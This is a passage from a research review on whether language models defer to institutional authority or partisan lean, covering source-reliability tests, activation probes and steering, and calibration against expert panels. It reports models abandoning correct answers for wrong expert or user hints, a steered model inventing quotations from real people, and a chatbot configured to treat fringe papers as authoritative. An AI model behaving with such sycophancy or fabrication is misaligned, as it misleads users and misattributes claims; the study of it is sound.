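The test is harsh on models that ignore the source. Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned the true and false numbers to sites independently of the sites' reliability, so ignoring the site did not make a model less accurate. A site's reliability on news may also be a poor guide to its figures on Angolan schools, which even an unreliable site could copy correctly from the World Bank. These points could justify ignoring the source, but not responding more to popularity than to reliability.

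A model could fail this test because it lacks information about which sites are reliable or because it doesn't use the information it has. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability before updating. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the external scores, so the models had some information about reliability. Their updates then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the external scores. Both causes contributed, and asking for the ratings first made the models use their information more. Instructing the models to weigh the evidence like a Bayesian also made them respond more to reliability, but it led them to abandon more of their correct answers.

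## Measurements inside the model

Changing the source in a prompt can change a model's answer, but researchers can't tell from the answer alone what happened inside the model. If deference and partisan lean are separate, researchers should also be able to distinguish them inside the model and change one while leaving the other mostly as it was. Several teams have looked for one or the other, mainly in small open models.

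### Directions, probes and steering

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, which several of these studies use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Each list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and the difference between two points gives a direction.

Researchers can find a direction for authority by running many prompts in which a physician endorses an answer, running the same prompts with a student in the physician's place, and subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. Alternatively, they can train a linear probe, which learns a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts a label, such as the party of a tweet's author. Researchers often measure a probe's success by its AUC, which here is the probability that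 a random Republican tweet scores as more Republican than a random Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, and removal takes out whatever lies along it:

steering: h′ = h + αv

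removal: h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction (scaled to length 1) and α is the strength of the push. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are, and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite.

### A physician's wrong hint

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, July 2026) traced wrong hints through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It used the same four medical ranks as Mammen and colleagues, from first-year student to board-certified physician, but every rank endorsed the same wrong answer. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma. Accuracy fell less with each lower rank. The paper is inconsistent about accuracy without a hint, though the drop is large either way. It gives the figure as roughly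 60%, but also describes the questions as ones the models had got right without a hint, which would make it 100%.

The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. The physician's answer overtook the right one at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. The researchers call these layers late, although layer 17 is only just past the middle of Llama.

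Joswin and colleagues trained probes to read the correct letter from the model's activations on prompts without a hint. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the hint erases the right answer from the model. But without the hint, the correct letter on these questions was also the letter Gemma was about to give, so the probes may have learned to read the upcoming answer instead. If so, they would fail when the hint made that answer wrong, whether or not it erased the right one.

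One of the paper's examples also counts against erasure. Gemma was given a question about a diabetic patient, along with a wrong hint from a physician. It still worked out that the bicarbonate in the patient's urine would be low, but then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate is high.

Adding the exact change that the physician's hint had made on a question switched 63% to 82% of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average change across questions switched at most 7%, no better than a random direction. This is partly expected because averaging over hints for A, B, C and D cancels the part that carries the letter. A fairer test added the average difference between the physician and the first-year student to runs that already contained a lower-ranked person's hint. That also had almost no effect, so the study found no general "trust this more" direction at that layer.

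### One expert or two

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, varied the number of experts and the position of their claim. Five models answered 285 multiple-choice questions, with fictional experts endorsing each of the three wrong options in turn. When the prompt gave the question first, then the experts' credentials and then their claim, the models chose the endorsed option this often:

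| Model | One expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 36.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.0 8B Instruct | 76.4% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.4% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.4% | 70.5% |

The two-expert prompt also states the wrong answer twice. Repetition alone can sway a model, so the second expert's authority may not account for the whole increase. The Instruct versions, which Meta trained to follow instructions, agreed with the experts far more than the versions without that training.

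Putting the claim after the expert's credentials instead of before them raised agreement by 2.6 to 9.9 points. The main text describes this as moving the claim from before the question to after it, but in the appendix the question comes first in both versions. The models may have responded more to a claim that came right before their answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how much each word pushed a model toward its answer. In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt, the experts' words contributed a larger share when the model agreed with the experts than when it resisted. This is nearly automatic, because a sentence endorsing option A tends to push a model toward A. Four of the five models also relied more on the claim, relative to the credentials, when they agreed than when they resisted. However, every claim came from an expert, so the study can't show how the models would have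 treated the same claim from someone without credentials.

Steering reduced agreement in all 30 combinations, in one case from 96.1% to 25.1%. For four of the five models, the best result was between 24.3% and 25.3%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that ignored the experts and got 60% of the questions right would choose the endorsed option only about 13% of the time. The steering results don't include accuracy, so steering may have damaged the models' ability to answer the questions at all.

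### Whether the user or someone else is the expert

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, seems to contradict these results. The researchers gave seven models exam questions along with a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", and the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. When the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced practitioner, the claimed level of expertise made little difference. The researchers concluded that models are swayed by a user's opinion but not by the user's authority.

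Their appendix suggests a different conclusion. It also reports what happened when the expert was a third party ("they believe") instead of the user. These are the changes in agreement, in percentage points, when the person went from beginner to advanced:

| Model | The user is the expert | Someone else is the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −2.9 | +11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −3.5 | +10.6 |
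| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 0.0 | +9.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −0.7 | +5.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | +7.2 | +2.1 |
| OPT 6.7B | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Falcon 7B | −3.0 | −6.4 |

All four Instruct models agreed more with third parties who had more expertise, which is closer to deference. They did not agree more with users who had more expertise, and following users largely regardless of expertise is sycophancy. Overall, the models agreed more with users than with third parties. Llama, for instance, agreed with 45.8% of advanced users' wrong answers and 35.3% of advanced third parties' wrong answers.

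Joswin and colleagues partly attribute the difference between their results and the earlier ones to this distinction between users and third parties. They add that "board-certified physician" is a recognized title, while the earlier study only described levels of skill, and that the earlier study's experts often worked in a different field from the question. The comparison in the table changes only whether the expert is the user or a third party, so that alone explains part of the disagreement. The title and the matching field may explain why the physician's effect was so much larger than 11 points.

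Wang and colleagues also argue that models don't represent a user's expertise internally, because the average activations for the three levels nearly coincide (cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997). But averages this close can still differ consistently, so a probe trained to distinguish beginners from advanced users would be a better test.

### Removing trust in a source

Kumar and Chopra found a similar split between users and sources inside larger models. They computed one direction from prompts in which a "verified source" gave a wrong answer and another from prompts in which a user did. Then they removed each direction from both kinds of prompt. These are the changes in agreement with the wrong answer in Qwen3.5 27B:

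| Direction removed | Wrong answer from the source | Wrong answer from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |
| The model's assistant persona | 0.0 points | −0.4 points |

Each direction mainly affected the behavior it came from. The pattern also held in GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo-3.1 32B. In OLMo-2 32B, removing the assistant persona reduced agreement with the source about as much as removing the source direction did, so the test could not separate the two effects. In Gemma 4, a related direction for authority showed whether an endorsement was present but did not reliably control whether the model followed it.

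These directions worked but the averaged physician direction did not, possibly because the researchers intervened at different layers. Kumar and Chopra removed Qwen's source direction at layer 5, long before the model forms an answer. By the layer where the physician's answer takes over, the model may already have combined the weight it gives the physician with the particular answer.

Large interventions can also produce effects that never occur when the model runs normally. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, avoided this by exchanging only values that the models had produced. One prompt stated that grass is definitely purple, and another attributed the claim to an unverified rumor. The researchers swapped the two prompts' activations along an authority direction at eight layers. They report closing 68% of the gap between the prompts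 in Qwen2.5 7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo-2 7B. Their measure adds the effects of swapping in both directions, so a complete exchange would score 200%. On average, each swap reproduced 15% to 34% of the effect of the wording.

The direction was also specific to its task. On questions about materials, a direction learned from questions about colors had only about 15% as much effect as one learned from questions about materials. In a separate test with facts about states and countries, probes could identify the high-authority prompts almost perfectly, yet changing the activations at any single layer moved the models' choices by less than 4 percentage points. Shih and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a model uses all the information a probe can detect.

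### A partisan axis from congressional tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes to measure partisan lean from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time. The probes did little better than chance in the first few layers, but their AUC passed 0.92 at layer 14. At layer 18 it was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets held out from training.

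Tam then steered the model along this axis while it completed 150 prompts on contested issues. When pushed left, it continued "Medicare for All would" by describing health insurance for every American. When pushed right, it wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed both this phrase and an invented estimate of the tax increase to Mo Brooks, a former Republican congressman. Many of the steered answers quoted real people and organizations, usually on the expected side, but Tam could not find the quotations anywhere.

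Under leftward steering, the model attributed some of its invented quotations to the health officials Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky, who directed the CDC from 2021 to 2023. Party and institutional authority may overlap inside the model. But the model may only have learned that Democrats like to quote these officials, which it could do without treating them as reliable. Rightward steering also led the model to cite medical authorities. On repealing Obamacare, it cited the American Cancer Society and two other health charities, all of which opposed repeal.

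That answer also shows that the axis measures political position imperfectly, since opposing repeal is a left-wing view. Removing the axis did not make the model neutral either, as it then described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care". The probe learned to recognize how members of Congress write, including their favorite topics and their complaints about whichever president was in office. Testing it on members and years not in the training data would show how much of the axis reflects party in general.

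### What later training changed

In a follow-up, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the Instruct model with the base version, which had only learned to predict text. On 84 prompts, the base model's scores on the partisan axis ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, where higher is more Republican. The Instruct model's ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39, and its answers presented several sides of each issue. Tam attributes the change to preference training, but Meta also trained the Instruct model on example answers, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

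Tam concludes that this training cut the connection between the partisan axis and the text but left the axis in place. To test this, Tam pushed both models along narrower directions, such as one for anti-Biden rhetoric. The base model's text became partisan, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. However, the Instruct model produced the partisan text and invented quotations in the earlier study, so some of the connection must remain. That study pushed along the whole axis, and possibly harder.

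The follow-up also found that the axis partly measures style. The Instruct model's average score was slightly Republican (0.17), although its answers were balanced. About two thirds of this score was a constant that reflected the average congressional tweet. Most of the rest came from a model feature that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets.

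Another feature, which Tam labels "institutional voice", points toward the Democrats. Pushing along it moved the partisan score by 1.16, almost as much as the same push along a feature for progressive advocacy (1.28). Both shifts are small next to the 12.00 from pushing along the axis itself. Still, a model that adopts the tone of a public agency could score as slightly more Democratic without any change in its political positions.

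### How overlap changes between layers

Two political directions can look similar at one layer of a model and separate at another. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed directions for economic equality (coded as left-wing) and civil authority (coded as right-wing). In Llama 3 8B, one of their methods gave the two directions a cosine of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. "Authority" here means state power over matters such as guns and free speech, so the result is not direct evidence about deference to what institutions say. But the overlap between directions for deference and partisan lean could also vary by layer.

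If two directions have a cosine of c, removing one of them leaves a fraction 1 − c² of a shift along the other. That fraction is 97% at a cosine of −0.17 but 28% at 0.85, where an intervention on one direction would almost inevitably disrupt the other.

The overlap at layer 8 probably reflects wording more than politics. Hu and colleagues found that left-wing and right-wing statements were hard to tell apart in the early layers. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) found that in two other 7-billion-parameter models, early layers capture wording and middle layers carry the strongest ideological signal.

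A low cosine between two traits' directions in a later layer is not enough to prove that the traits are separate. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, and directions nearly at right angles can still affect the same answers. Researchers also need to change one behavior and check whether the other changes.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found directions for agreement with users' wrong claims, agreement with their correct claims, and flattery, and steered models along them. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. Steering toward agreement with wrong claims changed that behavior by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the largest change in the other two behaviors averaged 1.0 point.

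Steering isn't always this selective. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy and found that it captured agreement in general. When users phrased their claims neutrally, the model was sycophantic only 5% of the time, so there was little to correct. Steering still reduced the model's agreement with correct claims about difficult facts by 30%. An intervention against deference could similarly make a model reject official statements that are true.

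### Testing both directions in one model

A joint test would start by computing a deference direction and a partisan direction in the same model. For deference, researchers could reuse the prompts that vary institution and party independently, and subtract the average activations for claims attributed to residents from the average for the same claims attributed to health departments. For partisan lean, they could compare left-coded and right-coded statements that name no source and share the same tone and format. These controls would keep party out of the deference direction and institutional style out of the partisan direction.

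They would then remove each direction in turn and measure both behaviors on new claims. The changes, in points, might look like this (all figures invented):

| Relationship between the traits | Deference direction removed: deference | Deference direction removed: lean | Partisan direction removed: deference | Partisan direction removed: lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | −40 | −2 | −3 | −15 |
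| One shared trait | −40 | −15 | −40 | −15 |
| Deference depends partly on party | −40 | −2 | −25 | −15 |

The last row describes a model that defers to agencies partly because it associates them with one party. Removing its partisan direction would make it less deferential, but removing its deference direction would barely change its partisan lean. The cosine between the two directions cannot show this asymmetry because it is the same in either order.

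The test would also need a control, using a random direction of the same size, and a check that the model can still answer ordinary questions. Researchers should score true and false official claims separately, because a model that stopped accepting either would be less deferential but not more accurate.

No known study had measured deference to institutions separately from partisan lean inside a model by December 2026. The nearest is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which steered 14 models from moral concern for authority toward concern for care. Their answers to one question about political ideology were predicted to shift to the left, but did so in only four models. Moral respect for authority is different from believing what institutions claim, and one question is a noisy measure of political lean.

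Llama 3.1 8B would be a convenient place to start. In that model, the physician's answer takes over at layer 17, Tam's partisan axis is at layer 18, and a user's opinion becomes dominant at about layer 19. The three may still have different directions, even though they are at similar depths. Researchers would first have to find a deference direction that works across subjects, since the averaged physician direction failed in this model and Shih and colleagues' direction came from simple questions about colors.

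A result from Llama might not apply to the leading models. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the source direction worked in only some of them. Outside researchers can't see the activations of closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so only their developers could run the joint test on them.

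## Comparisons with experts and calibration on contested claims

To judge whether a model's deference is justified, researchers need to know how often the institution and the model are right. This is simple to measure on trivia questions with known answers. A contested claim has no agreed answer when the model is asked about it, so researchers have to choose something else to score the model against.

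### Three targets

Researchers can judge a model's calibration on a contested claim against the later outcome, the distribution of expert opinion, or the strength of the published evidence, and the choice can change the result. Suppose that in March 2020 a model gave a 30% probability to airborne spread of the coronavirus. That estimate did badly against the later outcome but better against the opinion of infection-control specialists, many of whom agreed with the WHO that the virus was not airborne. It was at least defensible given the published evidence, which was thin.

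| Target | Main fault |
|---|---|
| Later outcome | It punishes reasonable estimates that turned out wrong, and many disputes never end |
| Distribution of expert opinion | Experts can share an error, and someone has to decide who counts as an expert |
| Strength of published evidence | Strong evidence sometimes supports a false claim |

Someone also has to judge the later outcome. If researchers treat a dispute as settled once an agency revises its page, they are scoring agreement with the agency's latest position. Prediction markets face the same difficulty. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that Polymarket, which pays out real money, has resolved some questions mistakenly or controversially.

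A score based on expert opinion rewards deference to experts, even when they are wrong. It also conflates the share of experts who accept a claim with the probability that the claim is true. When 70% of economists accept a claim, the probability that it is true could be well above 70% if they reached their views independently, or below 70% if they all relied on one bad study.

The third fault is common enough to study. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, used a list of 395 once-standard medical practices that a randomized trial later overturned. Nearly all carried the highest evidence grade before the reversal. Institutions usually assign these grades too, so a model that repeats one may be deferring to the institution that assigned it.

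### The Brier score

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it says 80%. The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a claim, and y is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. A lower score is better, and a model that answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose a model gives 95% to each of 100 official positions, and 80 of them prove right. Each right one costs 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong one costs 0.95² = 0.9025, so the score is

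(80 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.9025) / 100 = 0.1825.

If the model had assigned each claim a probability of 80%, it would have scored (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16. The difference of 0.0225 is the square of its overconfidence, 0.15. In general, if a share b of the claims are true and a model assigns every claim the same probability p, it scores b(1 − b) + (p − b)².

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. As *ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains, this means a model gets the best expected score by reporting its actual confidence, without exaggerating or hedging.

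A model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing correct official positions from wrong ones. If 80 of 100 positions are right, a model that assigns 80% to every position is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. To get a lower score, which is better, a model has to distinguish between the positions. If it assigned 95% to 60 positions, of which 57 were right, and 57.5% to the other 40, of which 23 were right, it would be just as well calibrated and would score 0.126.

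### Splitting the score

A single Brier score can't show whether a model's errors come from deference, partisan lean or excessive caution. Suppose half of the 100 official positions are left-coded and half are right-coded, and 80% of each half prove right. These three invented models all score 0.1825:

| Probability given to the official position | Right, left-coded | Right, right-coded | Wrong, left-coded | Wrong, right-coded |
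|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous model | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Left-leaning model | 95% | 65% | 95% | 65% |
| Cautious model | 55% | 55% | 32% | 32% |

The credulous model accepts every position, which could be deference, but only changing the named source would prove it. The left-leaning model's average confidence is 80%, equal to the share of positions that proved correct, so it appears well calibrated overall. When the results are split by party, however, it is 15 points overconfident about left-coded positions and 15 points underconfident about right-coded ones. Only the cautious model can distinguish correct positions from incorrect ones, and it would score far better if it expressed its judgments with more confidence.

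Splitting results by whether the official position was right measures how well a model distinguishes correct positions from incorrect ones, but researchers shouldn't use this split to judge calibration. If a model assigns 80% probability to every official position and 80% of them prove right, it is perfectly calibrated, yet it will have assigned 80% to every position that proved wrong. Splitting by party coding avoids this problem because the coding is known before the outcome. Together, the two splits extend the four-cell design from agreement to accuracy.

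### Models that know how the dispute ended

Past controversies are useful test cases because their outcomes are known, but a model's training data may include those outcomes too. A current model will probably answer that the WHO was wrong to deny airborne spread in March 2020. It could have learned this from the WHO's own later statements, and the test would then count deference to the WHO's new position as independence from the WHO.

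Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work reliably. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. The models still did much better on questions resolved before their training ended than on questions resolved afterwards. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, the subjects most tests of deference would cover.

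The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, whose training covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training had ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen in training.

Contamination can also make one model look better at forecasting than another. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on prediction-market questions. Leading commercial models appeared 35.8% better than small ones that run on a local computer, but the advantage fell to 8.9% on questions resolved after every model's training had ended.

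A model trained only on old text could be tested on the scientific disputes of that period, because its training data would not include their outcomes. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on texts written before 1913, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes another, Talkie, trained on texts from before 1930. But these models are too small and too unlike current chatbots to stand in for them. For a current model, the cleanest test is to record its probabilities on open disputes now and score them once the disputes are resolved.

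### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

Economics is useful here because expert consensus sometimes opposes the left and sometimes the right, so a model that followed economists would not consistently side with either. For example, most economists doubt that rent control makes housing more affordable, and most also doubt that income tax cuts pay for themselves.

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared the answers of 15 models with those of elite academic economists polled by the University of Chicago's Clark Center since 2011. They used 885 propositions and 45,983 responses from 179 economists. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They told each model it was an expert academic economist and asked it for one of five answers, a sentence or two of reasoning, and its confidence from 1 to 10.

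| Answer | Economists | Economists, without abstentions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | | Not offered |

The models almost never strongly agreed. Gürdal and Torul think the most likely cause is preference training that rewards neutrality. But a general aversion to strong answers should have made strong disagreement rare too, and the models strongly disagreed nearly as often as the economists did (7.0% of the time for Grok 4.1 and 6.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). The models also expressed uncertainty less often than the economists did, which doesn't seem consistent with neutrality.

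The researchers also tried to detect stronger conviction behind the models' mild answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a sample justification for each of the five answers to every question, and the researchers measured which sample each model's reasoning most resembled. This method puts 22.3% of the weight on "strongly agree". But the weights on the five answers range only from 13.9% to 24.2%, and a noisy method would also spread them fairly evenly. The method also matched the economists' most common answer much less often than the models' plain answers did, so its results are weak evidence of hidden conviction.

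This study defines accuracy as choosing the economists' most common answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash did so most often (64.6%) and Grok 4.1 least often (45.2%). Individual economists matched their colleagues' most common answer 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the economists' most common answer on 96.6% of questions, but this measure is lenient, since a model that always answered "uncertain" would meet it whenever that answer wasn't strong agreement or disagreement.

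The confidence ratings, read as probabilities, give Brier scores. The last column shows what each would have scored by stating its own average accuracy every time, b(1 − b):

| | Match | Mean confidence | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 67.4% | 0.238 | 0.231 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 64.9% | 0.247 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 84.8% | 0.270 | 0.229 |
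| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 80.4% | 0.277 | 0.237 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 84.1% | 0.396 | 0.248 |
| Economists | 52.4% | 57.8% | 0.321 | 0.249 |

All 15 models would have scored better had they reported the same confidence on every question, so overconfidence lowered their scores more than any information in their ratings raised them. The economists scored worse than most models, but the comparison is unfair to them because they were rating confidence in their own opinion, not the chance that their colleagues share it. The most confident economists tended to hold minority views.

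The models matched the economists less often on recent questions. When Gürdal and Torul controlled for how divided the economists were, about three quarters of this trend disappeared and the rest was not statistically significant. Some of the link between division and lower agreement is built into the measure, since the most common answer is harder to match when votes are split. Contamination, where a model has seen the answers in training, may also matter for some models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose sharply on questions published just after its training ended (p = 0.028), while Claude 3 Haiku's did not.

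The evidence is mixed on whether the models' match with economists hides a lean toward one school. Among economists who answered the same question, 10 of the 15 models matched those from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favor markets, more than those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. The differences were small, at about 2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gürdal and Torul also had that model imitate Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of Hoover. On the 346 questions where the imitations clearly disagreed, 14 of the 15 models were closer to the imitated Acemoglu, though this result depends on how well Claude imitates the two economists.

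Pairs of models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, and pairs of economists 39.1%. On the most divisive questions, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Models that almost never use one of the five answers will agree more often for that reason alone, but a gap this large suggests that asking several models is a poor substitute for asking several economists.

None of this shows deference, because no prompt included the economists' views. The study also doesn't separate questions where the consensus opposes the left from those where it opposes the right. Separating them would show whether a model's answers match the consensus only when it favors one side.

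### When the evidence favors one side

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of split, using published findings as the target. The researchers collected 10,490 effects, such as what a policy did to employment, from leading economics and finance journals. For each effect, four models labeled the results that a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 effects, and the published result matched one of them in 878 of those cases.

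On average, 20 models predicted the result correctly 70.3% of the time when it favored intervention and 59.8% when it favored markets. The gap was still 9.5 points after the researchers matched the questions for difficulty. It was widest in healthcare (20.2 points) and almost absent in trade (1.0 point). Seventeen models had a gap in this direction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had a slight gap in the other direction.

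Partisan lean could explain the gap, but so could knowledge of the literature alone. Of the 878 results, 57.7% favored intervention. A model that knew only this and guessed "intervention" 57.7% of the time would be right on 57.7% of the results that favored intervention and 42.3% of the others, a gap of 15 points. When the models' predictions matched one of the two expectations, they favored intervention 59.5% of the time, close to the true share. Researchers would need a set of results divided evenly between the two sides to distinguish partisan lean from sensible use of the base rate.

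### Can models judge the strength of evidence?

A model that could weigh studies well would have less need to defer to institutions. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 reviews by Cochrane, a respected nonprofit that synthesizes medical evidence. The models had to determine whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the evidence was uncertain or insufficient. DeepSeek V3, among the best, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of 284 questions. All the models gave too much weight to weak studies, and they agreed with the reviewers more often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain.

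Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale, and their grades were no better than chance. A probe of the models' activations did better, with a median AUC of 0.72, so the activations contained some information about the evidence grades. Most of that information came from the claims' wording, and it did not carry over to other topics or grading systems.

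Newer and larger models can rank hypotheses by how likely they are to be true, but the probabilities they give are poorly calibrated. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models a series of real experimental results in biology and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time. But neither model's Brier score was significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

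Training can fix this problem. When Igoe and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3 30B, to minimize errors in its probabilities, its best version scored 0.177. Models trained on two of the three areas of biology stayed calibrated in the third but lost much of their ability to rank hypotheses there. A developer could therefore probably train a model how confident to be about official claims in general, but not which ones to doubt in a field it wasn't trained on.

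### Measuring scientific opinion without a poll

Few subjects have a panel like the economists'. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the distribution of opinion from published papers instead. They studied high-temperature superconductivity, in which materials carry electricity without resistance at temperatures the standard theory can't explain. Physicists have argued about the cause since the 1980s.

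The researchers took the most cited tenth of each year's papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025, nearly 18,000 papers. They used GPT-5 mini to score, from the abstracts, how strongly each paper supported each of nine possible mechanisms, on a scale from 0 to 5. At least one mechanism was supported in 5,446 papers, which supported an average of 1.79 mechanisms each. Early papers favored the standard explanation, that atomic vibrations pair up the electrons. After copper-oxide superconductors were discovered in the late 1980s, support split among several rival explanations, with magnetic fluctuations prominent among them.

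This history matches what specialists already believed, which is encouraging, but Cheng and colleagues did not check the results against a survey of physicists. In their robustness tests on 50 papers, the largest disagreements came from switching models, and all the models they tried were from OpenAI.

The result also depends on how papers are counted. A second version gave more weight to papers that had more citations and used newer techniques, with a technique's weight halving about every 14 years. In copper oxides, this weighting shifted support toward waves in the density of electric charge. Both versions measure what physicists publish and cite. Cheng and colleagues caution that citations don't necessarily reflect the truth.

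Superconductivity would make a good control topic for tests of deference because experts disagree about it, but the disagreement isn't partisan and no public agency has an official position on it. If a model is as overconfident about how electrons pair in superconductors as it is about vaccines, neither partisan lean nor deference to official authority is likely to be the main cause.

### Moving toward experts or toward the model's own view

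Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared two ways for a model to vote on someone's behalf. A delegate predicts how the person would vote. A trustee votes for what it thinks is best for the person, by estimating the short-term and long-term benefit of each option and computing

benefit = α × short-term + (1 − α) × long-term.

GPT-4o wrote 100 profiles of imaginary American voters. Then GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku cast those voters' votes on contested policies, such as immigration, and on five policies where experts largely agree: cutting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, free trade, fluoridated water and vaccination.

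Trustees that emphasized the long term usually voted with the experts more often than delegates did. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Agreement with the experts rose most in votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles, from 68% to 87%.

The trustees' shift toward the experts' positions may not reflect deference, because the models already agreed with the experts on all five policies when asked for their own view. Trustees also moved toward the model's own view on the contested policies, where there was no expert consensus to follow. Claude Sonnet moved 17 points on the expert-backed policies and 15 on the contested ones. For Republican profiles, agreement with the models' own view on contested policies rose from 19% to 62%. The simplest explanation is that a trustee votes according to the model's own view, which matches the experts' view on the policies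 where they have a consensus. Testing this explanation against deference would require a policy on which the model's own view contradicts the experts, and the study has none.

### A chatbot configured to trust fringe papers

A model's agreement with experts can also disappear without any retraining. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set up two custom versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-5.1. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative science, and told it to treat them as authoritative. One version covered gravitational waves and the other covered the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory explains.

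Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. The fringe version got mostly zeros on the fine-structure constant, where it presented several incompatible derivations as though they supported one another. The non-physicists on the team could not tell the good answers from the bad ones without help.

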